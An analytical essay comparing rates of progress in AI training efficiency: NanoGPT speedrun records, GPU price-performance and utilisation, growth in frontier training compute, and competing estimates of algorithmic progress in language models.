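Most of the early speedup came from training on less text. By early 2025, the model reached the target after 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction. Training time fell 15-fold, from 45 minutes to 3, so the time per token fell by a factor of only 1.1.

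This seems inconsistent with the table, where the improvements in code and precision up to that point multiply to about 1.8. Some of the other changes must have made each token slower to process. Muon, for example, added calculations that contributors later split among the GPUs. Much of the engineering went into recovering speed lost by adopting better learning methods.

Even perfect utilisation would have made Karpathy's run less than three times faster. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, so the run did about 6 × 124 million × 10 billion, or 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At their 16-bit peak, its eight H100s could have done 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the 45 minutes it took, so the run achieved about 35% utilisation.

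*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also finds, from the record logs, that almost all of the speed-up came from doing fewer FLOP, and that everything else contributed a factor of about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. The FLOP estimates are rough because AI models extracted them from the logs. The post also predates the autumn 2026 records, which rely more on 8-bit arithmetic and on lookup tables that use memory but little computation.

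Engineering mattered somewhat more among the smaller improvements of 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates the seconds saved by 16 changes. Ten changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved about 9.

Even the 6.7-second run must have saved most of its time by doing less arithmetic. At their 8-bit peak, which is twice their 16-bit peak, eight H100s could do about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 6.7 seconds. So the run did at most a seventieth of the original arithmetic, and probably much less, since no real program reaches the peak. The objection that saving FLOP does not save time is therefore mostly wrong for this contest.

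### How fast is that per year?

The speedup depends greatly on the starting point. From May 2024 to October 2026, training time fell 68-fold (5.7-fold a year) without Brunborg's run and 403-fold (12-fold a year) with it.

Those rates are misleading because the contest started from Karpathy's replication of a 2019 design, which was already five years out of date. METR found that the first 20 records came mostly from importing or adapting existing techniques, and that only Muon was a new invention. Contributors were applying several years of published research in eight months. Measured from GPT-2's release in February 2019, the same gains come to 1.7-fold a year without Brunborg's run and 2.2-fold with it.

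After this catching up, the record fell from 179.8 seconds in February 2025 to 85.56 in March 2026, or about 1.9-fold a year. A third of the later records used ideas that METR classes as invented in the contest. Progress came in many small steps. In a July note, METR (2026) estimates from interviews with two prolific contributors that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At that rate, halving the training time takes about 1,100 hours, or roughly $165,000 of labour at METR's assumed wage. The estimate is very uncertain, but this is far less than the cost of developing a chip.

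METR also had AI agents try to improve the March 2026 record, and their results showed how easily noise can look like progress at this level. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve on it, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

### From GPT-2 to today on the same budget

Contests that start in 2024 don't capture earlier software gains. METR quotes an estimate by Parker Whitfill that GPT-2 training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill's estimate of the gain from reducing FLOP alone is much lower, about 1.6-fold or 1.7-fold a year. Over the whole period, that leaves a speedup of roughly 20-fold from improvements that a FLOP count doesn't capture.

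Much of that factor may depend on how the old program is run. An H100 is about 15 times faster in 16-bit matrix arithmetic than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so old 32-bit code would run much more slowly on it than 16-bit code. Switching to 16-bit numbers does save time, but it can happen only once, and it requires a chip with units for 16-bit matrix arithmetic.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a much smaller factor. It compares the estimated cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, up to $50,000, with the $672 that Karpathy spent on a replication in 2024. After accounting for hardware that was ten times cheaper and training that used a third as many FLOP, it attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 to better utilisation and other software gains. However, its hardware figure is based on an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which applies only to 8-bit or sparse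 arithmetic. Using the ordinary 16-bit peak, which is half that, halves the hardware gain and doubles the software factor to about 4.5.

Willison (2026) quotes a more recent cost comparison from nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chatbots. In January 2026, nanochat took about three hours and $73 on eight H100s to train a model that beat the largest GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Karpathy puts GPT-2's original training cost at about $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Hardware accounts for part of the drop, since a dollar bought about six times as much computation in 2026 as in 2019, based on the chips' peak 16-bit speeds and the prices involved. That leaves nearly 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, for everything else.

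Karpathy's estimate of the original cost may be too high. He counts 32 TPU chips at $8 an hour each, but that was the hourly price of a device with four chips. If OpenAI used 32 single chips, the original cost was about $11,000, and the gain from everything except hardware falls to 1.6-fold a year.

### Can a small contest stand in for frontier training?

The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, and METR warns that what helps at that size may differ a lot from what matters above 100 billion. Jordan agrees that some of the techniques are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the output scores. Contributors have also spent more than two years tuning dozens of settings to a single target.

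Jordan answers the charge of overfitting with an experiment on a model twelve times larger. Scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, the October 2024 version matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. At the original size, the same month's version was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline, so the gain mostly carried over to the larger model but seems to have shrunk. The comparison is loose because the 2.5-fold figure is based on a test score and the 3.5-fold figure on the loss. Muon has been the most widely adopted of the changes, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models, adopted versions of it.

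Brunborg's record is a harder case. The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that repeats. On passages such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, they reduced the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. However, most of the overall gain came from common phrases.

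The hints make the model better at predicting web text, which is what the contest measures. But a large model may already have memorised many common phrases, and looking up a quotation helps little with reasoning. The table also draws on nearly four times as much text as Karpathy's run. This one record gained as much as all the earlier progress since January 2025, so it seems unwise to expect its sixfold gain in larger models.

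### Changing only the optimiser

A separate track of the speedrun holds the data and the network fixed, lets entrants change only the optimiser and its settings, and counts training steps instead of time. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 AI models on this track, and the percentages in its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* imply that the starting point was 3,290 steps and the best human result was 2,600. Intense competition over the optimiser alone reduced the steps by a factor of about 1.27. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best among the AI models, with 2,726 steps.

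Part of the speedup comes from tuning. Prime Intellect found that AI agents were very good at sweeping through settings and combining known methods, but needed human records to keep improving. A new optimiser can easily look better than it is if its inventors tune it harder than the one they compare it with.

Counting steps also ignores how long each step takes. Jordan says that the older Adam optimiser needs about 1.5 times as many samples as Muon in this setting, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. Training became only 1.26 times faster with the record that introduced Muon, and the overhead was reduced later, when contributors rewrote the code.

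### Timed rates beside FLOP-based rates

Converting all the gains to yearly factors allows a rough comparison with the FLOP-based studies. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, corresponds to a 1.4-fold gain per year.

| Measurement | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP to reach AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| FLOP for a given image accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | – | 2.5 |
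| Time, DAWNBench on eight V100s | 2018–2020 | 41 | 5.5 |
| Time, speedrun after the catching up | 2025–2026 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Time, speedrun measured from GPT-2's release | 2019–2026 | 68 | 1.7 |
| The same, with Brunborg's run | 2019–2026 | 403 | 2.2 |

The language-model times improved at about the rate that the FLOP studies found for images, and somewhat faster than Moore's law. The agreement is partly luck, since the tasks and years differ, but it shows that gains in FLOP do not always disappear when training is timed. They largely disappeared for the image networks of 2017 to 2019. That could not happen in the speedrun, because a change had to save time to set a record.

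Training speed on DAWNBench improved much faster than any of the FLOP-based rates, but most of the gain came from making better use of a chip that the first entrants had left 95% idle. A trend in peak hardware speed counts the V100's full 125 trillion FLOP/s from the day it went on sale, but users got much of that speed only after two years of work on software.

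## How fast has machine-learning hardware improved?

Hernandez and Brown compared their 44-fold saving with Moore's law, which gives an 11-fold gain in seven years and a 32-fold gain in ten. Moore's law describes the growth in transistor counts, but someone who pays for training cares about arithmetic per second, per dollar or per watt. Some of these have grown faster than Moore's law and some more slowly.

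Estimates of hardware progress depend heavily on which rule is used. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists Moore's law next to Huang's law, a rule of thumb named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under which speed doubles about every 13 months. At that rate, speed would increase 89-fold in seven years, twice the algorithmic gain. The same list includes an estimate that ordinary processors took 2.3 years to double their speed per dollar, which implies only an eightfold gain in seven years.

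### Measured rates

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per chip has grown by about 60% a year since 2015. It finds that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives a lower rate per chip, 36% a year, because it counts only 16-bit arithmetic and leaves out the extra gains from matrix units and shorter number formats. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports that memory bandwidth doubles every four years.

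The last column of the table extends each rate over seven years, for comparison with the 11 and the 44.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, by Moore's law | 1.41 | 2 years | 11 |
| Peak speed per chip, since 2015 | 1.6 | 1.5 years | 27 |
| Peak speed per chip, 16-bit only | 1.36 | 2.3 years | 9 |
| Peak speed per dollar, since the early 2010s | 1.32 | 2.5 years | 7 |
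| Peak speed per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 16 |
| Peak speed per watt | 1.3–1.4 | 2–2.7 years | 6–11 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 4 years | 3.4 |

None of these rates reaches the 1.7-fold annual growth needed for a 44-fold gain in seven years. Moore's law is an acceptable approximation of growth in price-performance, since one of the two per-dollar estimates is higher and the other is lower.

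Speed per chip has grown faster than speed per dollar because chips have become more expensive. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), about six times as much. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 is about 47 times as fast as the P100, so it does about eight times as much computation per dollar. That gain over six years matches Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years. Epoch AI calculates a 17-fold gain per dollar, but this would require the H100 to be about 100 times as fast as the P100, so the figure seems to be based on the H100's peak speed in 8-bit or sparse arithmetic.

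The newest price-performance figure avoids this problem. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so doubling the speed by halving the bits does not count as an improvement. It then weighted the chips by how much buyers spent on them each quarter. On this measure, inflation-adjusted performance per dollar grew 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%.

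Three years is a short period for such an uneven trend. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. However, a longer comparison also gives 49% a year. The GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100.

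Estimates of how fast energy efficiency grows conflict. The overview of AI chips gives both a growth rate of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but efficiency growing 40% a year would double in about two years, and doubling in 2.7 years takes only 29% a year. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* supports the faster rate. The slower rate fits the overview's example, in which the B200 of 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which finds growth of 34% a year for whole machines, almost entirely from better chips.

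Memory has improved the most slowly. If 16-bit speed doubles every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every four, the number of FLOP a program must do per byte to keep a chip busy doubles about every five years. That matches the roughly twofold rise from the V100 (2017) to the H100 (2022). But the four-year figure dates from 2023, and the B200 (2024) exceeded that pace, with 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth after two years.

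Peak FLOP/s can also understate hardware progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, and peak FLOP/s doesn't measure improvements in either.

### Where the growth in peak speed came from

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, breaks down the gain in the peak speed of Nvidia chips. Speed rose from about 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 in 2024, a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years, or a doubling every year. The last column below divides the gain among the factors in proportion to their logarithms, so that equal factors get equal shares.

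| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5 | 30% |
| Finer manufacturing, from 28 nanometers to 4 | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (2:4 sparsity) | 2 | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon in one package | 2 | 8% |

Matrix units save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. In Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while a single 16-bit multiply-add, which counts as two operations, takes 1.5, so overhead uses 95% of the energy. The matrix instruction that Nvidia introduced with the V100 does 128 operations for 110 picojoules plus the same overhead, which is then only 21% of the total. The energy per operation falls about 14-fold, close to the 12.5 in the table. Dally's slides divide the overhead by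 the arithmetic energy for the early instructions but by the total energy for the later ones, so they understate the later overhead relative to the earlier.

Manufacturing contributed only about a threefold gain, according to Dally's talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Moore's law would have given 64-fold over the same 12 years. The spacing of the wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. The names of the manufacturing processes, 28 and 4 nanometers, suggest a sevenfold gain, but Dally calls those names "a little bit made up". However, Dally infers the threefold gain from performance per watt, not from a count of transistors. Some of the 12.5-fold gain from the matrix units also depended on having more transistors, since the units are made of them.

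Bigger chips can supply those transistors when density stalls. Nvidia's specifications show that the RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card from 2018, has 55% more transistors than its predecessor, the GTX 1080 Ti. Its chip is 60% larger, so transistor density fell slightly. Larger chips cost more to make, which is one reason speed per chip grows faster than speed per dollar.

The 5,000-fold figure overstates progress in training because its endpoint is a speed in sparse 4-bit arithmetic, which is meant mainly for running finished models. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 reaches about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, about 570 times the K20X's 32-bit speed. This is a gain of 1.7-fold a year, the same rate as the 44-fold algorithmic gain. However, the B200 costs far more than the K20X, and its 16-bit arithmetic has half the precision of the K20X's 32-bit arithmetic.

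### Who gets the credit for shorter numbers?

Multiplying in 16 bits saves time only if the chip has circuits for it and the network can still learn at that lower precision. Nvidia designed its 2012 chips for graphics and scientific computing, so deep learning ran on them in 32 bits. The V100's matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which keeps small terms from being lost to rounding. Programs that train in 16 bits usually also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit weight.

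The 4-bit format in Blackwell chips relies even more on method. Each small group of numbers has its own scaling factor, and a clipping rule makes a few extreme values less accurate so that the rest can be represented more precisely. According to Dally, this combination makes 4-bit numbers about as accurate as ordinary 6-bit ones.

Splitting the 32-fold gain equally between the circuits and the methods is reasonable, since neither is very useful without the other. Gains multiply, so each would account for a factor of the square root of 32, or about 5.7.

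| Credit to hardware for shorter numbers | Hardware gain, 2012–2024 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| Half | 880 | 1.8 |
| None | 160 | 1.5 |

Even Dally's factor of 32 for shorter numbers depends partly on how he divides the total gain among the rows of the breakdown. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the peak speed of commercial chips, so going from 32 bits to 4 should give a factor of eight. Dally bases his figure on energy instead, because multiplying numbers half as long takes only about a quarter as much energy. If the true factor is eight, some of the gain he credits to shorter numbers belongs in other rows.

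Whether lower precision counts as algorithmic or hardware progress matters less than it seems for the comparison of 44 with 11, because neither FLOP counts nor transistor counts reflect the length of the numbers. The move from 32 to 16 bits gave about a twofold gain. Splitting that gain equally between algorithms and hardware would multiply both the 44 and the 11 by 1.4 and leave their ratio unchanged.

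Hardware trends that include gains from smaller number formats will probably slow down. The formats commonly used for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

### From the GTX 580 to the cards of 2018

The 11-fold estimate can be replaced with the specifications of real products. AlexNet's designers trained it on two GTX 580s, a gaming card that Nvidia (2010) launched at $499 with 512 cores. Each core can do a multiplication and an addition per tick, at 1.544 billion ticks a second:

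512 × 2 × 1.544 billion = 1.58 trillion FLOP/s

Its closest successor in 2019, when EfficientNet appeared, was the RTX 2080 Ti. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Unveils “Titan RTX” Video Card* (2018) also gives speeds and prices for the Titan RTX, a more expensive card for researchers, and for the V100, the data-centre chip of the time. The matrix speeds in the table are for 16-bit multiplication with 32-bit sums.

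| Card | Arithmetic | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Price | Speed vs GTX 580 | Speed per dollar vs GTX 580 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 32-bit | 1.58 | $499 | 1 | 1 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 32-bit | 14.2 | $1,199 | 9 | 3.7 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 16-bit matrix | 56.9 | $1,199 | 36 | 15 |
| Titan RTX | 16-bit matrix | 130 | $2,499 | 82 | 16 |
| V100 | 16-bit matrix | 112 | about $10,000 | 71 | 3.5 |

The 44-fold algorithmic gain is still far larger than any hardware gain per dollar in the table. Even the cheaper versions of the RTX 2080 Ti, which started at $999 according to the launch announcement reprinted by Worthplaying, give a 17-fold gain per dollar at their slightly lower speed. Adjusting for inflation since 2010 would add roughly another 15%.

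Per card, the Titan RTX and the V100 are each more than 44 times as fast as the GTX 580, but the gain depends on the starting point. The GTX 580 was already almost two years old when AlexNet won its contest in 2012. The Titan RTX is only 33 times as fast as the K20X, which Nvidia released later that year.

The RTX 2080 Ti launched nearly eight years after the GTX 580. Under Moore's law, doubling every two years would give a 16-fold gain over eight years, which is close to the 15-fold gain per dollar measured for programs that can use the matrix units. For programs that need ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the gain was 3.7-fold, far below Moore's law.

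Prices reflect commercial decisions as well as engineering. The RTX 2080 Ti uses the same chip design as the more expensive Titan RTX, but it runs at half speed when it adds up products in 32 bits, as training usually requires. With 16-bit sums, it reaches 113.8 trillion FLOP/s and provides 30 times the GTX 580's speed per dollar. The limit seems meant to steer professional buyers to the Titan RTX.

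These comparisons set a reduction in operations against a gain in peak speed, and real programs achieve neither in full. On a large GPU, EfficientNet-b0 reduces training time only two- or threefold compared with AlexNet, which is less than its reduction in operations. Hardware gains are also smaller for a network limited by memory bandwidth. Between the GTX 1080 Ti and the RTX 2080 Ti, peak training speed rose fivefold, but bandwidth rose only 27%. A network full of depthwise convolutions would have gained little from the matrix units. A dense network such as ResNet-18, which trains about 4.4 times faster than AlexNet by the rough estimate above, could have gained much more. In running time, the algorithmic gain for images was about as large as the gain per dollar in plain 32-bit arithmetic and smaller than the gain from matrix units.

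### Utilisation in large training runs

Epoch AI estimates that utilisation in large runs rose 1.1-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 1.2. It may not have changed at all, though nothing in the data suggests that it fell. Over seven years, the central estimate would double the speed companies get from hardware with a given peak speed, and the top of the range would raise it 3.6-fold. But the estimate covers only models whose utilisation could be worked out, and developers may be more willing to publish details of runs that went well.

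Better software can make a chip faster after it goes on sale. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, companies compete to train specified neural networks as fast as they can. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, reports that better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster on these tests within two and a half years. The newer H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first results. These are the best results from eight tests, and Nvidia chose to present them, but they show that comparing a new chip with an old chip's first results can count software gains as hardware progress.

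If utilisation grew 1.1-fold a year from the 35% achieved in Karpathy's 2024 replication of GPT-2, it would reach 100% in 11 years, a level no real program achieves.

### How fast the largest runs have grown

The training compute of frontier language models has grown much faster than any chip has improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% range of 4-fold to 6-fold a year.

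Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so if the growth rates for cost and compute cover the same years, a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much training compute each year as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78% of the growth, and cheaper or better-used computation accounts for the other 22%.

Epoch AI's breakdown of growth in training compute since 2018 gives a similar answer using a different method. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of a run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. More chips and longer runs, which both cost more money, account for about 73% of the growth. Faster chips account for the remaining 27%, although they cost more too. Chip speed in these runs grew more slowly than the 1.6-fold annual trend for new chips, partly because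 the analysis starts in 2018. Starting in 2017 raises the growth to 1.6-fold a year.

Dally gives chips a larger role. Training a leading model took about 10 million times as much arithmetic in 2024 as in 2012, and Dally attributes a factor of 5,000 to faster chips and a factor of 2,000 to using many at once. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips would then account for slightly more than half of the growth. But the 5,000-fold figure assumes sparse 4-bit arithmetic, which companies did not use to train those models. With the 570-fold gain in 16-bit speed, the share from faster chips falls to 39%, and more chips and longer runs must account for the remaining factor of about 17,500.

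*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, cost $7 billion, and that the hardware cost of leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 each year. Their power needs doubled annually, despite the gains in efficiency.

Wentworth's premise that scaling had slowed has held up poorly. *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* contrasted rapid progress in algorithms with a "leisurely ~2x increase" in the size of large models, and assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 10 months. Since 2020, it has actually doubled in about half that time. The largest known run as of September 2026, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 40 to 80 times the estimate Wentworth used for GPT-4, which came out little more than two years earlier. Even if GPT-4 actually used twice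 that estimate, compute grew close to fourfold a year or more between the two models.

The slowdown may partly reflect which programs were counted. Wentworth measured growth starting from AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's 2024 study excluded AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master because they used most of their compute to generate data by playing games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards.

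Wentworth's figure for image recognition is a 2.5-fold saving in compute a year. With compute growing 5-fold a year, that no longer matches the gain from scaling, but it is still well above the 1.3- to 1.5-fold annual improvement in the computing power a dollar of hardware buys.

Growth in training compute could still slow. The length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, the 5-fold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Companies could make up the difference with more chips, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the largest runs would need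 a rising share of the world's supply.

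## How fast are language-model algorithms improving?

The peak computation that a dollar of AI hardware buys has grown 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year. A comparable rate for language-model algorithms is harder to find than it was for image networks, because repeating Hernandez and Brown's experiment with large language models would cost too much. Researchers instead estimate the rate from models that others have already trained, treating algorithmic progress as a residual, the improvement left over after they account for extra compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital doesn't explain.

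### Working backwards from finished models

Most statistical estimates start from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its prediction error) from its size and the amount of text it trained on. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to such a law:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens of training text, and t the number of years since a base year. The exponents α and β measure how much a bigger model and more text help. The rates a and b measure how fast better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

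An error in the scaling exponent causes an error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, as a simplified example shows. Suppose loss is proportional to compute^(−0.1), so that using ten times the compute cuts it by 21%. Suppose also that each year's models have a 10% lower loss than the previous year's at equal compute. A year of progress then lowers loss as much as using (1/0.9)^(1/0.1), or 2.9, times the compute. If the exponent were 0.2, the same yearly improvement would be equivalent to only 1.7 times the compute.

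Such errors are likely because compute and methods improved together. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's image study, explains that separating their effects requires models that used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their year, and few such models exist.

Researchers can measure progress without assuming a scaling law by tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. They record the first model to reach that level and each later model that does so with less compute than any before it, then fit a line to these records. If the first model used 10²⁵ FLOP and a model released 18 months later needed 10²⁴, the requirement fell by a factor of 4.6 per year. However, only a handful of models set records at each level, so one unusual model can change the slope. A statistical fit of a scaling law in effect averages over many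 levels, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) cautions that it needs a lot of data and that the law is unlikely to hold exactly.

### The estimates

Ho's team fitted its equation to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The team also estimated that an older design would need 7.2 times as much compute to match the Transformer, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. This factor, called the compute-equivalent gain, equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

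The often-repeated figure of a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023 comes from the same paper and extends the yearly rate over the whole period. Ho and colleagues warn that nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and that some methods may help only at large scale. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and the researchers attribute 60% to 95% of the performance improvement to scale.

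Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure than loss. Individual benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the paper combines 38 of them into one capability score for 179 models. It then assumes

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the paper compares models of different sizes within a family, since a company trains a whole family with one recipe. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

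That result depends on just twelve LLaMA models. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives a 4-fold rate, and using only LLaMA 3.1 gives a 20-fold rate. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7-fold. This is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the algorithms' effect is attributed to compute. A regression with a time trend gives 20-fold. Estimates from largely the same data therefore differ by a factor of about seven, depending on the estimation method.

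Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracked the least compute used to reach each of twelve levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median rate of improvement was 16-fold a year. The 60 in the title is a weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgment, and it is sensitive to individual models. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, using a very large amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. The trend line for that level implies a 30,000-fold gain a year. When a commenter objected, Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model trained with a lot of compute. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16.

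For the statistical fits, the ranges in the table are 95% intervals, except for the 1–50 range, which also spans the three LLaMA families. For the least-compute method, the ranges show the spread across capability levels. For the overall guesses, they are 80% intervals.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | Statistical fit | 2.5 | 1.4–10 |
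| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical fit | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | k from model families | 6 | 1–50 |
| | k from all models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| | Regression with time trend | 20 | 7–40 |
| | Least compute, median | 10 | 2–400 |
| Scher | Least compute, median | 16 | 2–30,000 |
| | Overall guess | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI's survey | Overall guess | 10 | 2–50 |

Every central estimate is above the Moore's law rate of 1.4-fold a year, but several of the ranges extend down to that rate. According to Epoch AI's survey, updated data widened the 2024 study's range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The survey's author, Anson Ho, also led that study.

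Estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how soon someone can match an existing model with less compute. Forecasting how fast the best models will improve requires the gain at the frontier, which may be smaller because followers can copy methods and learn from the leader's outputs. This distinction doesn't arise for hardware, since a cheaper chip helps leaders and followers alike.

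Ho's guess of 10-fold a year also looks odd over a longer period. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a gain of about a million-fold between two fairly similar designs, which Ho finds hard to attribute to algorithms alone. A direct comparison gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

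### Do better laboratories use more compute?

The statistical fits assume that all laboratories are equally good in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the result in either direction. If the best laboratories also train on the most data, the fit mistakes the effect of their skill for the effect of scale and understates algorithmic progress. If good methods let a laboratory compete with less data, the fit overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second, though these estimates depend on how much the laboratories differ in skill.

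Whitfill's evidence tentatively suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. The exponent β on data is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho's team. The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times as large makes the rate nine times smaller. Because growth compounds, a 3-fold yearly gain becomes 3^(1/9), or 1.13-fold, which is slower than the growth in chips' memory bandwidth. Ho's survey calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

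The ninefold correction is probably much too large. With an exponent of 0.37 in Whitfill's simplified equation, growth in training data of more than about 12% a year would by itself predict a bigger fall in loss than the models achieved. Training sets grew far faster than that, so the newer methods would have to be worse than the old ones. Something besides selection must therefore explain the difference between the two exponents. Ho's team attributes it to the scale of the models in its data, and Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass. A later estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which Ho's survey lists, is again about 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

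### Better data or better algorithms?

All the observational estimates count better training text as algorithmic progress. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that the term is misleading because most of the gain they measure comes from better data. Early language models trained on lightly filtered web pages. Companies now filter heavily, generate text with other models and pay experts to write examples of the tasks they want a model to do.

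Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models from scratch. For each stage from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public text collection to represent it. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections ranged from web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered. Patel and Han then combined old and new recipes with old and new text and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

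| What changed, 2019–2025 | Total gain in compute | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 12-fold | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24 |
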